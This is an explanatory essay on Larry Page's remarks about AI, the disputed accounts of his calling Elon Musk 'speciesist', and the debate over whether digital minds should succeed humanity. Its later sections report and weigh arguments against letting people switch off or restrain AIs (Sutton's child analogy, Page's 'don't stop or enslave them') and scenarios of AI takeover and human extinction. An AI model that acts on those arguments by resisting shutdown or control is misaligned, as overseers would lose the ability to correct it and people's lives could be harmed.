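# Larry Page's reported views on AI and his "speciesist" dispute with Elon Musk

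## What Larry Page has said about AI in his own words

Larry Page (born 1973) is an American computer scientist and businessman who founded Google with Sergey Brin in 1998. His father was a professor of computer science and artificial intelligence at Michigan State University, according to the American Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*. Page was Google's first chief executive. Eric Schmidt replaced him in 2001, and Page returned to the job in 2011. In 2015 he began running Alphabet, Google's new parent company, and he left that post in December 2019. He still sits on Alphabet's board, and he and Brin together hold a controlling interest.

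In debates about the future of AI, Page is best known for a quarrel with Elon Musk, who says Page called him "speciesist" for putting humanity's survival ahead of the interests of machines. The physicist Max Tegmark describes Page as someone who would welcome digital life (minds that run on computers rather than in biological bodies) as humanity's successor. Both accounts come from other people. Page himself has spoken publicly about AI only a handful of times, nearly all between 2000 and 2014, and usually while discussing another subject, such as search or jobs.

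Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Someone is speciesist if they give a being's interests less weight merely because of its species or, in this dispute, because it is digital. Page uses none of these terms in the transcripts of his 2000, 2007 and 2014 remarks, so any position on them drawn from those remarks is an interpretation.

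### Search as artificial intelligence, 2000 to 2007

Page and Brin were still doctoral students at Stanford when they gave a joint interview at a summit in London, which Fortune (2025) dates to October 2000. Asked what he saw himself doing in ten or twenty years, Page replied, "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google," according to the transcript published by the American Academy of Achievement. He reasoned that a perfect search engine would understand everything on the Web and exactly what the user wanted. Since almost everything is on the Web, it could answer any question, and he considered that artificial intelligence. He added that "we're nowhere near doing that now" and that Google's daily work was to get incrementally closer.

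Page had wanted to build AI since Google's early days, long before the company had a laboratory devoted to it. But he describes a tool that takes a person's question and gives back the right answer, and he doesn't say whether it would have aims or interests of its own.

The same idea appears in a May 2002 talk at Stanford. In one clip, Stanford eCorner's *Google Mission* (2002), the speaker says Google's mission means that the company "would basically understand everything in the world". The machine transcript of a second clip, Stanford eCorner's *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002), is badly garbled, but the speaker, apparently Page, seems to equate a finished search engine with artificial intelligence. Page reportedly repeated the idea in London in May 2006, putting search at "only 5 percent of the way there". This quotation deserves less weight because Rough Type's *Inside the Google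 mind* took it from another blog's summary.

In a plenary lecture at the American Association for the Advancement of Science's annual meeting in February 2007, Page made his most substantial remarks on how AI might come about. Two records of the lecture agree closely. *Google Founder* (jabo..., 2007) is a listener's transcription of a news video, posted to an online group interested in data compression. *Google and AI* (dmodha, 2007) is a short report by a blogger.

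Page predicted that AI would be "a lot of computation" and owe much less to clever algorithms. Human DNA, he said, compresses to about 600 megabytes, smaller than Linux, Windows or any other modern operating system, and that has to include whatever is needed for "booting up your brain". He inferred that the brain's basic algorithms "probably aren't that complicated" and that a brain differs from a computer program mostly in how much computing it does, though he called this a theory and a guess.

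Page was estimating the size of the learning machinery. A genome does not contain what a person knows, so that knowledge has to come from somewhere else, which limits his argument but does not refute it. The poster who transcribed the talk made a related point later in the same thread, that a child starts from its genes but then learns through words what generations of other people have worked out. Page had a source in mind too, since he went on to say that the Web was "a pretty close approximation" to everything. His argument has held up well as a forecast that AI would be built with fairly simple learning methods, enormous computing power, and a large part of the Web as raw material.

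In the same lecture, Page said that some people at Google were "really trying to build artificial intelligence" and to do it on a large scale. He thought very few people anywhere were working on the problem and that AI was closer than most people thought. This was a much bolder view than his "nowhere near" of seven years earlier.

The lecture also has some bearing on the later dispute, because someone who thinks of the brain as a modest program running on a lot of hardware can easily imagine a mind running on other hardware. In 2007, Page did not take the further step of saying that such a mind would have moral status, meaning interests that count morally for its own sake, or the step beyond that of saying it might rightly take humanity's place.

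### The TED conversation, March 2014

Charlie Rose, the American television interviewer, questioned Page on stage at the TED conference in Vancouver on 19 March 2014, according to Lashinsky's *Dispatch from TED* (2014). Google had just bought DeepMind, a London AI company, and Rose asked where it fitted in. In TED's transcript, *Where's Google going next?* (2014), Page again begins his answer with search. He says Google wanted computers to understand their users, so it worked on speech recognition, which was poor, and used machine learning (programs that improve by finding patterns in data) to make it better. Engineers then ran machine learning on YouTube videos, and the program formed a concept of a cat without being told what a cat was. "We realized there's really something here," Page said.

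Page then showed a film of DeepMind's software playing old video games. The program received the pixels on the screen, the controls and the score, and learned to play a set of games, some of them better than any human. In a boxing game, it learned to pin its opponent down and score many points. Page called the learning "unsupervised", a loose use of the term, since by his own account the program had the score to learn from. He was excited by having "one program that can do a lot of different things". That generality is the basic idea behind AGI, though he did not use the term. As an everyday application, he asked the audience to imagine this kind of intelligence "thrown at your schedule" or at their information needs.

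Rose asked twice where the technology stood and how fast it was moving. Page replied that the state of the art was recognizing cats and improving voice recognition, and he offered no forecast. Neither man mentioned that such systems might become dangerous. When the talk turned to privacy, Page worried that people would be too cautious and "throw out the baby with the bathwater". He argued that opening anonymous medical records to researchers would save 100,000 lives that year. A few months later he estimated that much the same scheme would save 10,000 lives in its first year, so neither estimate can be well supported. He also said that technology needed "revolutionary change, not incremental change".

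The exchange most relevant to the quarrel came near the end, when Rose recalled, hesitating over the wording, that Page had once talked of leaving his money to Elon Musk rather than to a charitable cause because he trusted Musk to change the future. Page agreed, saying that Musk wants to go to Mars "to back up humanity" and that "that's a worthy goal".

By praising Musk's aim of backing up humanity, Page endorsed, in front of an audience, a project meant to help humanity survive a disaster on Earth. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he did not care whether people survived. But the remark is limited evidence of his views. It was half a sentence in an answer about whether companies deserve the money that people usually give to charities, and it mainly describes Musk's aim. Page did not say what humanity needed backing up against, and nobody asked him whether a digital descendant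 would count as a backup. The remark also does not date from the time of the quarrel with Musk, which most accounts put in 2015, a year after the TED conversation, and one puts in 2013.

### Jobs and the working week, 2014

Page's longest public discussion of how AI might affect people is about work. It took place when the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla interviewed him and Brin before an audience of company founders. According to Lorenzetti (2014), in *Google's Larry Page*, the video was released on 3 July 2014. Khosla's firm publishes the transcript as *Fireside Chat with Google Co-Founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page* (Khosla, Page and Brin).

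When Khosla asked how far AI had come, Brin answered, not Page, so anyone quoting from this session has to check who is speaking. Brin said that Google hoped DeepMind's work would one day lead to "fully reasoning AI", and that people should presume machines will someday "reason, think and do things better than we can". These remarks come closer to describing superintelligence than anything Page himself has said publicly. Page was sitting beside Brin and did not object, but that is weak evidence that he agreed.

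When Khosla suggested that machines might take over more than half of existing jobs, Page said this had happened before, since 90 percent of people used to be farmers. He argued that the things people need to be happy, including housing, security and opportunities for their children, take very little labor to provide, by his guess less than one percent of the work now being done. If that is right, it is "just not true" that everyone must work frantically to meet people's needs, and a society with capable machines should be one of abundance. Page took the word "abundance" from a book by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis.

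He saw two obstacles. The first was that many people are unhappy with nothing to do and want to feel needed. The second was that existing industries match people's needs poorly, which he blamed for much environmental damage. He said he was "pretty worried" and that "we're not going to have a good outcome" until somebody solved this.

Page proposed sharing out the remaining work. Richard Branson, the founder of Virgin, had told him about trying to persuade British employers to hire two part-time workers in place of one full-time worker, so that more young people would have at least half a job. Page extended this idea to a coordinated cut in everyone's working week. Nearly everyone he asked wanted more time off, so shorter hours would spread the jobs around and give people something they liked. He did not explain who would coordinate the cut or what would happen to workers' pay.

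Brin immediately disagreed. He said people always want more goods, entertainment or creativity, so in the near term the need for labor would shift rather than disappear. Page answered that nothing guaranteed the two would match, then added that "nobody really knows the answer to that question".

He returned to the theme that autumn, telling the *Financial Times* that it made no sense for people to go on working inefficiently just to keep a job. Business Insider's *Google CEO* (2014) summarizes his view in its headline as a prediction that computers will take people's jobs, and "there's no way around that".

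In both interviews, Page judges a good outcome by whether people have houses, time with their families and a sense of being useful. This is some evidence against the picture of a man eager to see people replaced, but it is limited because he is talking about automation in an economy that people still own and run. His dispute with Musk is about whether people should keep running it if something far more capable came along, and Khosla did not ask him about that.

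### After 2015

Page's public appearances then nearly stopped. In a stage interview in November 2015, he said that companies had to be "more ambitious" and, when asked whether any existing company was a model for Alphabet, answered "Um, no" (Murray, 2015). *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2018 that he had not dealt with the press since 2015. His health alone could explain this, as he has had trouble with his voice since 1999, and by 2013 both of his vocal cords were paralyzed.

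Page's backing of Singularity University gives some indirect evidence of his views. Diamandis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil founded it in 2008, with Page's help, to teach people about fast-moving technologies. Its name refers to the singularity, a predicted moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Page's support shows that he took people with such expectations seriously, but it doesn't show which of their beliefs he shared, and Diamandis's main theme is abundance for humans.

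In March 2025, the technology news site *The Information* reported that Page and a small group of engineers were building Dynatomics, a company that would use AI to design physical objects for a factory to make. It is his latest known AI venture and evidence that he still wants to put AI to use, but it has no obvious bearing on digital successors.

Page appears to have made no public statement about AI in 2025 or 2026. A December 2025 Fortune article on Page and AI quoted remarks he made in October 2000. Brin, by contrast, has returned to Google and talks about the subject. *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language* (Liang, 2026) reports that Brin took open questions at an event in Silicon Valley and discussed how AGI should be defined.

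Page is not known to have discussed, in any interview, speech or article, the risk of AI causing human extinction, whether digital minds could have moral status, or whether he would accept them in humanity's place. He has not publicly confirmed or denied using the word "speciesist", or explained it. The closest he has come to addressing any of this is the half-sentence about Mars.

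## The quarrel with Musk, as different people tell it

Page and Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, were friends for more than a decade before they fell out. Musk often slept at Page's house in Palo Alto when he was in Silicon Valley. Page found this funny. He told the journalist Ashlee Vance, for a 2015 biography of Musk, that his friend was "kind of homeless", a remark Fortune repeated in September 2023. Page said Musk would email to ask whether he could come over that night.

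AI was a regular subject on those nights. Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), wrote in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* that Musk brought up its dangers "almost obsessively" and Page was dismissive. Vance also wrote that Musk had come to fear that his friend, out of naivety, "may very well be working on the end of mankind". So they had probably disagreed for some time before they argued in front of others at a birthday party for Musk in Napa Valley, California.

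### What guests at the party reported

Apart from Musk, Max Tegmark is the only person at the party known to have described the argument under his own name. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, dates the party to 18 July 2015 and names Musk and his then wife, Talulah, as the hosts. Tegmark and Page had dinner with their wives and discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page considered a red herring. Later, after cocktails, Page and Musk began a long debate about the future of AI and what people should do about it. It went on by the pool into the early hours, and the circle of listeners and hecklers kept growing.

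As Tegmark tells it, Page passionately defended digital life as "the natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution". He thought things would almost certainly turn out well as long as people gave digital minds their freedom and didn't try to stop or enslave them. Tegmark calls this position digital utopianism and considers Page its most influential exponent. Page also argued that life ought to spread through the Galaxy and could only do so in digital form. His main worries were that paranoia about AI would delay all this and that the military would take AI over. Musk kept pressing him for details, including why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about, but Tegmark records no answer to that question.

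At the end of the passage, Tegmark writes that Page "at times" accused Musk of being "specieist", which Tegmark explains as "treating certain life forms as inferior" just because they are made of silicon rather than carbon.

Tegmark's is the earliest of the main accounts, and he heard the argument himself, but he wrote only a summary, up to two years later. The only word he quotes from Page is "specieist", and the explanation of the word could be Page's or Tegmark's own. Tegmark also isn't neutral. He is a personal friend of Musk, who advises Tegmark's Future of Life Institute and has given it a large donation, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*. The institute promotes research on AI safety, so Tegmark was on Musk's side of the question too. But his account doesn't read like an attempt to make Page look bad. He writes about Page with obvious affection, calls him thoughtful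 and soft-spoken and his defense of digital life eloquent, and remarks that Page seemed outnumbered that night.

The other account to draw on guests' memories is *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation from December 2023. The reporters spoke to more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, two of whom had been at the party. The article describes a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015, for family and friends only, at a resort with cabins. After dinner on the first night, Page and Musk sat down near a fire pit beside the swimming pool. As their argument grew intense, some of the more than 30 guests moved closer to listen.

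Page, who has had vocal cord problems for years, spoke in a whisper. He said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that if that happened, humanity was doomed. Page insisted, with some frustration, that his utopia was worth pursuing, and finally called Musk a "specieist". Many of the listeners seemed astonished but amused, and went to bed thinking they had heard just another esoteric debate at a Silicon Valley party.

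It is hard to say how far this confirms Tegmark's account, because Metz and colleagues do not name their two guests. They spell the insult in the same odd way as Tegmark and also write of a "digital utopia", so they may have interviewed him or read his book. But Tegmark's passage does not mention the merger with machines, the competition for resources or the whisper. Those details came either from Tegmark, remembering more when a reporter asked him, or from somebody else's memory.

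### Isaacson's version and the lawsuit

Isaacson, who does not claim to have been at the party, sets it in 2013. In his version, Musk first argues that without safeguards AI systems might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or even extinct. Page asks why it would matter if machines someday surpassed humans in intelligence, or even consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk answers that human consciousness is a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page asks why machine consciousness would not be just as valuable, and accuses Musk of being a "specist". "Well, yes, I am pro-human," Musk says. "I f-cking like humanity, dude."

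Isaacson gives no source for the scene, but Musk is the most likely source. He talked to Isaacson about AI at length and agreed that Isaacson could use what he said, and his lines in the scene are the strongest. Isaacson also writes that Page "considered that sentimental nonsense," an opinion Page may never have spoken aloud, and there is no sign that Isaacson asked him about it. The scene is probably best read as Musk's account, written up by a biographer.

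Musk co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later left it. His 2024 legal complaint against the company includes the same exchange. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman* quotes lines from the complaint that include the spelling "specist" and the reply "Well yes, I am pro-human", both of which also appear in Isaacson's 2023 book. The lawyers may have taken the lines from the book or from Musk himself, but either way the complaint adds no new witness.

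### Musk's own retellings

Musk has told the story many times. In April 2023 he told Tucker Carlson on Fox News that OpenAI exists because he used to stay at Page's house and talk to him late at night about AI safety. He was fairly careful this time, saying that "at least my perception was" that Page did not take the subject seriously enough. He also said that Page wanted digital superintelligence, or a "digital god, if you will", as soon as possible. Fortune quoted him as saying that Page hoped to "[become]" a digital god, but the magazine supplied the bracketed verb, and Musk more likely meant that Page wanted to build one.

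Musk has also accepted the label. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* quotes him as saying, "Yes, I'm a specist, okay. You got me." The article takes the word to mean that he favors humans over other mammals, which is close to its usual sense but misses what the two men were arguing about. In May 2023 Musk told CNBC that he had constantly urged Page to be careful and that Page was "quite cavalier" about the danger.

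*What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) reports a fuller version that Musk gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast on 9 November 2023. Musk again described staying at Page's house. He said that Page did not care about AI safety, "or at least at the time he didn't", and at one point called Musk a speciesist for being pro-human. Musk said he replied, "Well, what team are you on Larry?" Isaacson had printed a different comeback two months earlier. Musk may have said both, in one argument or in two, but comebacks are also what people are most likely to improve when they retell a story.

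Musk gave his most serious version under oath in Oakland on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. A reporter in the courtroom recorded the testimony in The Ringer's *Elon Musk Takes the Stand for … Uh, Humanity?* (2026). Musk testified that he had asked Page, "what if AI wipes out all the humans", and that Page said "that will be fine as long as AI survives". Musk said he told Page that this was insane, and that Page then "called me a species-ist for being pro-human".

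Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports the same exchange in slightly different words, with Musk saying Page used the insult "because I care about humans more than AI". The reporters agree on the substance, but anyone quoting the testimony word for word should use the court's transcript. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, also quotes Musk as saying, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'"

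By then the story was familiar, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called it "oft-told". The Ringer's reporter thought Musk told it so abruptly that she might not have followed it if she hadn't already known it. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* described him as monotone for most of the day and most animated when he talked about Page. Musk recalled thinking, "This is nuts."

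The oath gives this version some extra weight, since lying in court has penalties that lying on a podcast does not. But Musk also had more at stake than before. His own lawyer was questioning him, and his case was that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity he had helped found to protect humanity from companies like Google. Testimony that a Google founder was indifferent to human extinction suited that case well. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury later sided with OpenAI, but the dispute did not depend on what Page had said.

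### When and where it happened

| Account | Date | Place | Listeners | Page's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | 18 July 2015 | Napa party, by the pool | A growing circle of guests | "specieist" |
| Isaacson, September 2023 | 2013 | Napa party | None mentioned | "specist" |
| Musk on the podcast, November 2023 | None given | Apparently Page's house | None mentioned | "speciesist" |
| Metz and colleagues, December 2023 | July 2015 | Napa party, fire pit by the pool | Some of more than 30 guests | "specieist" |
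| Musk in court, April 2026 | 2015, according to Roytburg | Page's house, according to The Ringer | None mentioned | "speciesist", spelled variously |

The differences in spelling don't matter, because everyone was writing down a spoken word. The dates matter more, and 2015 is much better supported. Tegmark was a guest and gives the exact day, while the Times ties the party to a particular birthday. Roytburg's date may not be separate evidence, because she explains the insult in almost the same words the Times used in 2023 and could have taken the year from there rather than from court testimony.

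Isaacson's date also matters because he uses the argument to explain Musk's reaction to the DeepMind sale. He writes that Musk was "therefore dismayed" to hear at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, and that Musk then tried to stop the sale. Google's purchase became public in January 2014. If the argument took place in July 2015, it came about a year and a half too late to explain Musk's reaction.

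The accounts may all be partly right. Page and Musk were friends who argued about AI for years, and they could easily have done so at more than one birthday party. Tegmark's "at times" implies that Page used the word "speciesist" more than once that night, and he may well have used it earlier in private. That would also explain why Musk's own telling tends to set the argument in Page's house and leave out the pool and the crowd. Alternatively, Musk may have merged several conversations into one, as people do with stories they tell often. There is good evidence for a public argument in July 2015, but the only source for one in 2013 is Isaacson, who probably relied on Musk.

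### What several witnesses support, and what rests on Musk

The evidence that Page called Musk a speciesist is about as strong as it can be for a private remark. Tegmark published it in 2017, the Times reported it after interviewing guests, and Musk has confirmed it under oath. Musk has proudly adopted the label, though he might have been expected to deny an unfair charge or play it down.

Page's hopes for digital life are nearly as well supported. The accounts differ in emphasis. In Tegmark's, Page talks about life spreading through the Galaxy; in the Times's, about humans merging with machines; and in Isaacson's, about the next stage of evolution. In all three, he welcomes nonbiological minds and is impatient with people who fear them.

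The claim that he would accept human extinction is different. It has appeared in Reuters, The Ringer and elsewhere, but all of these reports come from one man speaking in one courtroom. Neither Tegmark nor the Times has Page saying it. Tegmark's silence counts for something here, since he listened to the debate, shares Musk's worries and was writing a book about this very subject. If he had heard Page say that it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity, he had every reason to print it. What he does report points a little the other way, because his Page is confident that things will turn out well. (He doesn't say well for whom.)

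The closest thing to independent support is the line in the Times about many intelligences competing until the best one wins. Someone who said that could expect humans to lose, or could expect them to have merged with the machines by then, as Page had just predicted. Musk concluded that humanity was doomed, and Page reportedly replied by defending his utopia, which is not quite the same as agreeing with Musk's conclusion.

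Musk's own account also changes. In Isaacson's version, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans. In Musk's testimony two and a half years later, Page says it would be fine if they wiped out humans. Isaacson may have softened what he heard, and Page's question could be a reply to Musk, who has just mentioned extinction in that scene. But the difference is important, because many people who would accept machines being more intelligent than they are would strongly object to being killed by them.

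None of this shows that Musk made the remark up. If the conversation took place late at night in Page's house, nobody else may have heard it, so the lack of a second witness proves little. Page could also have said something like it as a provocation, or in answer to a hypothetical question, without it being his settled view. Musk has sworn that Page made the remark, but nobody has corroborated it.

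Musk's broader complaint that Page "did not care" about safety deserves similar caution. It is a judgment about Page's attitude, and Musk hedged it twice in 2023. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly turn out well will look careless to someone who thinks it may kill everyone, even if the optimist has thought it through.

### How the friendship ended

According to Metz and colleagues, the two men stopped speaking soon after the party, and Musk later called the insult "the last straw". In their account, Musk ended the friendship over a philosophical disagreement.

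Musk usually tells it differently. He says that Page ended the friendship because Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI researchers. In 2015 Musk persuaded Sutskever to leave Google and become a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI. Fortune, drawing on Isaacson's biography, reports that Sutskever got a salary of $1.9 million and a large starting bonus. "Larry felt betrayed and was really mad at me for personally recruiting Ilya," Musk told Isaacson, adding that Page "refused to hang out with me anymore". Musk answered that nobody would have needed a counterweight to Google if Page had been less cavalier about safety.

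Musk repeated this on the podcast, saying that the friendship broke over OpenAI and that recruiting Sutskever was "the key moment". He called it one of the toughest recruiting battles he had ever had, mostly against Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, while Sutskever went back and forth. He testified in court that Page and Sergey Brin had repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay, and that afterwards Page "refused to speak to me ever again".

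Musk is fairly believable on this point. He has told it the same way since 2023, and it doesn't especially flatter him, since it makes a quarrel over the fate of humanity partly a fight over an employee. The timing also fits. Page and Musk both attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board on 14 August 2015, about a month after the party, so they had not yet cut off all contact. The friendship could have cooled in July and ended when Sutskever left. Still, Musk's word is the only evidence that Page felt betrayed.

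In 2016 Fortune still listed Musk and Page among business leaders "you didn't know were BFFs", though according to Isaacson they were barely speaking by then. Musk said in November 2023 that he would like to be friends with Page again.

Page has not disputed these accounts. Neither he nor a spokesman is known even to have declined to comment, though Tegmark's book has been in print since 2017. He was not a party to Musk's lawsuit and does not appear to have testified at the trial. Because Page has hardly spoken to the press about anything since 2015, his long silence about such a damaging story is much weaker evidence that it is roughly true than it would be for most executives.

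## Is it speciesist to prefer that humans keep the future?

Page never published an argument for welcoming digital life, so anyone who wants to test his charge against Musk has to piece one together from what other people heard at the Napa party. By Tegmark's account, Page made four claims there:

1. Digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.
2. Life ought to spread through the Galaxy and beyond, and it can do so only in digital form.
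3. If people let digital minds be free, and don't try to stop or enslave them, the outcome will almost certainly be good.
4. Alarm about AI could delay this future, or could lead the military to take AI over.

Metz and colleagues report two predictions that do not appear in Tegmark's book:

5. Humans will eventually merge with intelligent machines.
6. Many kinds of intelligence will one day compete for resources, and the best will win.

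In both accounts Page then accuses Musk, and the accusation supplies a moral premise:

7. It is speciesist to treat a mind as inferior merely because it is digital.

Page does not say in either account that humans should let digital minds have the future even if humanity disappears, though commentators usually conclude that this is his view. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone, partly because merging with machines is different from being replaced by them. A person who merges with a machine arguably goes on living in an altered form, while a person who loses a competition for resources may die. Someone could therefore welcome merging and still dread replacement.

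The distinction between them is not always clear, though. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended a symposium in New York in September 2025 for people who want AI to succeed humanity. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), she describes a biologist there who was excited about merging humans with AI and expected only a select group to make it through, which would mean replacement for everyone else.

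### What "speciesism" means

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, while campaigning against experiments on animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. He credited Ryder, whom he had invited to co-write the book, according to *Science and Speciesism*. Singer defined speciesism as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favor of the interests of one's own species and against those of others.

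The definition rests on his principle of equal consideration of interests, under which people should, in moral deliberation, give equal weight to the like interests of everyone their actions affect. Interests are alike when they are comparable in kind and size. Equal consideration does not require equal treatment, since a pig has an interest in avoiding pain but none in voting.

Singer wrote about animals, but his principle doesn't depend on a being's biology. If a computer program can suffer, its suffering counts as much as an equal amount of human suffering. Discounting that suffering because the program is software is no more justified than discounting a pig's suffering because the animal is a pig. Page's extension of the word "speciesist" to AI is therefore fair. But a program that cannot suffer or want anything has no interests to weigh.

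Not every philosopher accepts the principle. Shelly Kagan, as quoted in BioEdge (2025), objects that Singer says "pain is pain" without arguing for it, and that the moral line between sentient and nonsentient things also rests on intuition. Kagan would give extra weight to beings with the potential to be persons. This would give Musk's position little support, because a sophisticated digital mind might well be a person.

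But equal consideration does not by itself require humans to make way for digital minds. Suppose 8 billion people could hand the Earth over to 80 billion digital minds that do not exist yet, each somewhat happier than a person. Equal consideration protects the people's interests, including their interest in staying alive, and leaves open whether anyone should create the minds. The conclusion that people should give way needs a further premise, roughly that the best future is the one with the largest total of well-being, whoever enjoys it. Singer has discussed this "total" view alongside a rival, the "prior existence" view, which counts only beings who already exist or will exist whatever one decides. On the rival view, the happiness the digital minds would have is no reason to create them.

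The philosopher Derek Shiller, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, argues that people should "engineer our extinction" so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. This goes much further than saying that speciesism is wrong. Still, if 80 billion artificial creatures existed, their interests would count, and in a conflict over resources they could outweigh those of 8 billion humans. Someone who accepts equal consideration and wants humans to keep the future has good reason to be careful about which minds to create.

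### Three futures

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, describes a future in which humans and AIs live together peacefully for a while and the AIs have recognizable hopes and dreams. If such AIs were conscious, a law that let owners torment them for fun because they were made of silicon would be plainly speciesist, and so would denying them any legal protection for that reason. It would not be speciesist to ask for evidence that an AI was conscious, or to limit its power. Whatever it was made of, a mind that could copy itself a million times before an election would be a problem for any democracy.

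Machines might replace humans without being conscious. In Alexander's extreme case, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, leaving no consciousness, art or philosophy anywhere. Objecting to this cannot be speciesist, since the machines have no interests for anyone to discount. The only prejudice could be in deciding that the machines were unconscious just because they weren't biological.

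Over dinner, Page dismissed as a red herring the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious. Tegmark uses the same phrase for worries about AI consciousness, but he is discussing danger, and a driverless car hurts the person it hits whether or not it feels anything. Consciousness matters enormously to whether a successor would be worth having. If Page meant that it was irrelevant there too, he undercut his own accusation of speciesism, because one can't be unfair to something that has no point of view. But in Isaacson's version, Page asks why machine consciousness would be less valuable than the human kind, which suggests that he did care about it.

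The third possibility is that conscious AIs replace humans. It would be speciesist to say that their lives were worthless because they were digital, but not to say that they had no right to kill people who wanted to live, since the same objection would apply to human killers. Alexander imagines a fleet of conscious, advanced aliens coming to exterminate humanity and take the Earth's resources. He bets that "even Larry Page would support Team Human", though this is a guess about Page, not evidence of his views. He adds that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Alexander bases his argument on basic rights to life, liberty and property, and he would be most willing to accept successors who did not take over by force.

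In the hard version of the question, nobody uses force or violates anyone's rights. People have fewer and fewer children, conscious AIs gradually take over their work and culture, and the last humans die in comfort. If this is still a loss, it is because it matters that humans continue to exist, and anyone who thinks so has to defend being partial to them.

### Partiality to one's own kind

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended favoring humans in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture from near the end of his life. He begins by arguing that the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it, but they are important to us. When people hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they try to rescue them for that reason alone, without claiming that humans are the finest things in creation.

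Singer had appealed to the point of view that Williams rejects. Singer's principle draws on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that one individual's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe".

Williams also thinks the comparison with racism fails. Racists who had to justify themselves seldom relied on race alone, and instead made false, self-serving claims about black people's intelligence or character. "It's a human being" works as a reason without such support. He concedes that the preference for humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

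One of his points about animals weakens his defense when the other party is a digital mind. He notes that animals cannot ask for or understand justifications, so humans will always act as their trustees, and the only moral question is how humans should treat them. A conscious AI could ask for a justification and make its own case against human privilege, probably better than Singer can.

Williams imagined capable, well-meaning aliens who propose to take charge of humanity for the general good. He thought only one question would then remain, "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). Singer answered that this question is familiar from wars and from ethnic and religious conflicts, where people use it to make doubters look like traitors. He said it divides the world into us and them and pushes aside the question of what is right. The philosopher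 Julian Savulescu has objected that species membership is arbitrary and that speciesism resembles racism more than Williams admits. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against both critics.

Singer's reply works well against loyalty as an excuse for harming outsiders, but less well against loyalty as a reason for keeping something going. In *Why I am not a successionist*, a blogger concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans, but still opposes handing over the future because of a preference for one's own kind, like the preference for one's own family. Most people think parents may spend more on their own children than on strangers' children, but may not rob strangers to do it. By the same standard, humans may decline to build their own replacements, which wrongs nobody because the replacements don't yet exist, but they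 may not mistreat digital minds that do exist.

Samuel's argument in Vox resembles Williams's. Successionists say people should accept extinction if something more valuable can replace them, and she asks, "more valuable to whom?" She says that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us." This is a good answer to anyone who asks humans to give way for the sake of cosmic evolution, but not to a digital mind that says its life is valuable to it. Samuel doesn't think humans should simply stay as they are. In her view, humans have never been a fixed category, and classical humanism has no good account of which changes to embrace.

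### Would free digital minds turn out well?

Even if Page was right about speciesism, his optimism would still depend on his predictions about how free digital minds would behave. Musk doubted that they would spare what people value, and Tegmark records no reply from Page.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial, error and reward), compared making an AI to having a child and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn the child off for doing the wrong thing. He was speaking to David A. Price for a Wall Street Journal essay published in October 2025, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. If AIs have interests, this is a real moral point, and people who talk only about control tend to miss it.

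But a child is born with human feelings and grows up among people who share them, while an AI has whatever goals its makers gave it, on purpose or by accident. Tegmark worries more about competence than malice, because a superintelligence would be very good at achieving its goals, whatever they were. The choice between freedom and slavery also leaves out the option of working on what digital minds will value before setting any of them free.

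Alexander would want a successor to be conscious and to consist of distinct individuals, and he isn't sure that many copies of one model working together would be more like a nation than a hive mind. He would also want it to have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these would come with almost any goal, since even the paperclip maker needs physics, but others might not. He suspects that music, for example, is a by-product of the way human brains happen to work. He concludes that the AIs he could accept as heirs won't appear by default. A defender of Page could answer that consciousness may come with any sufficiently capable information processing. Alexander allows that this is possible, but nobody knows whether it is true, so it is a poor basis for saying "almost certain".

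Calling digital life "natural" does little to show that it would be good, since smallpox was natural too. A competition for resources rewards whatever is good at getting resources, so the "best" who win it may be best only at that, like weeds in a neglected garden. Page could reply that he also called digital life desirable, because it could carry life to the stars.

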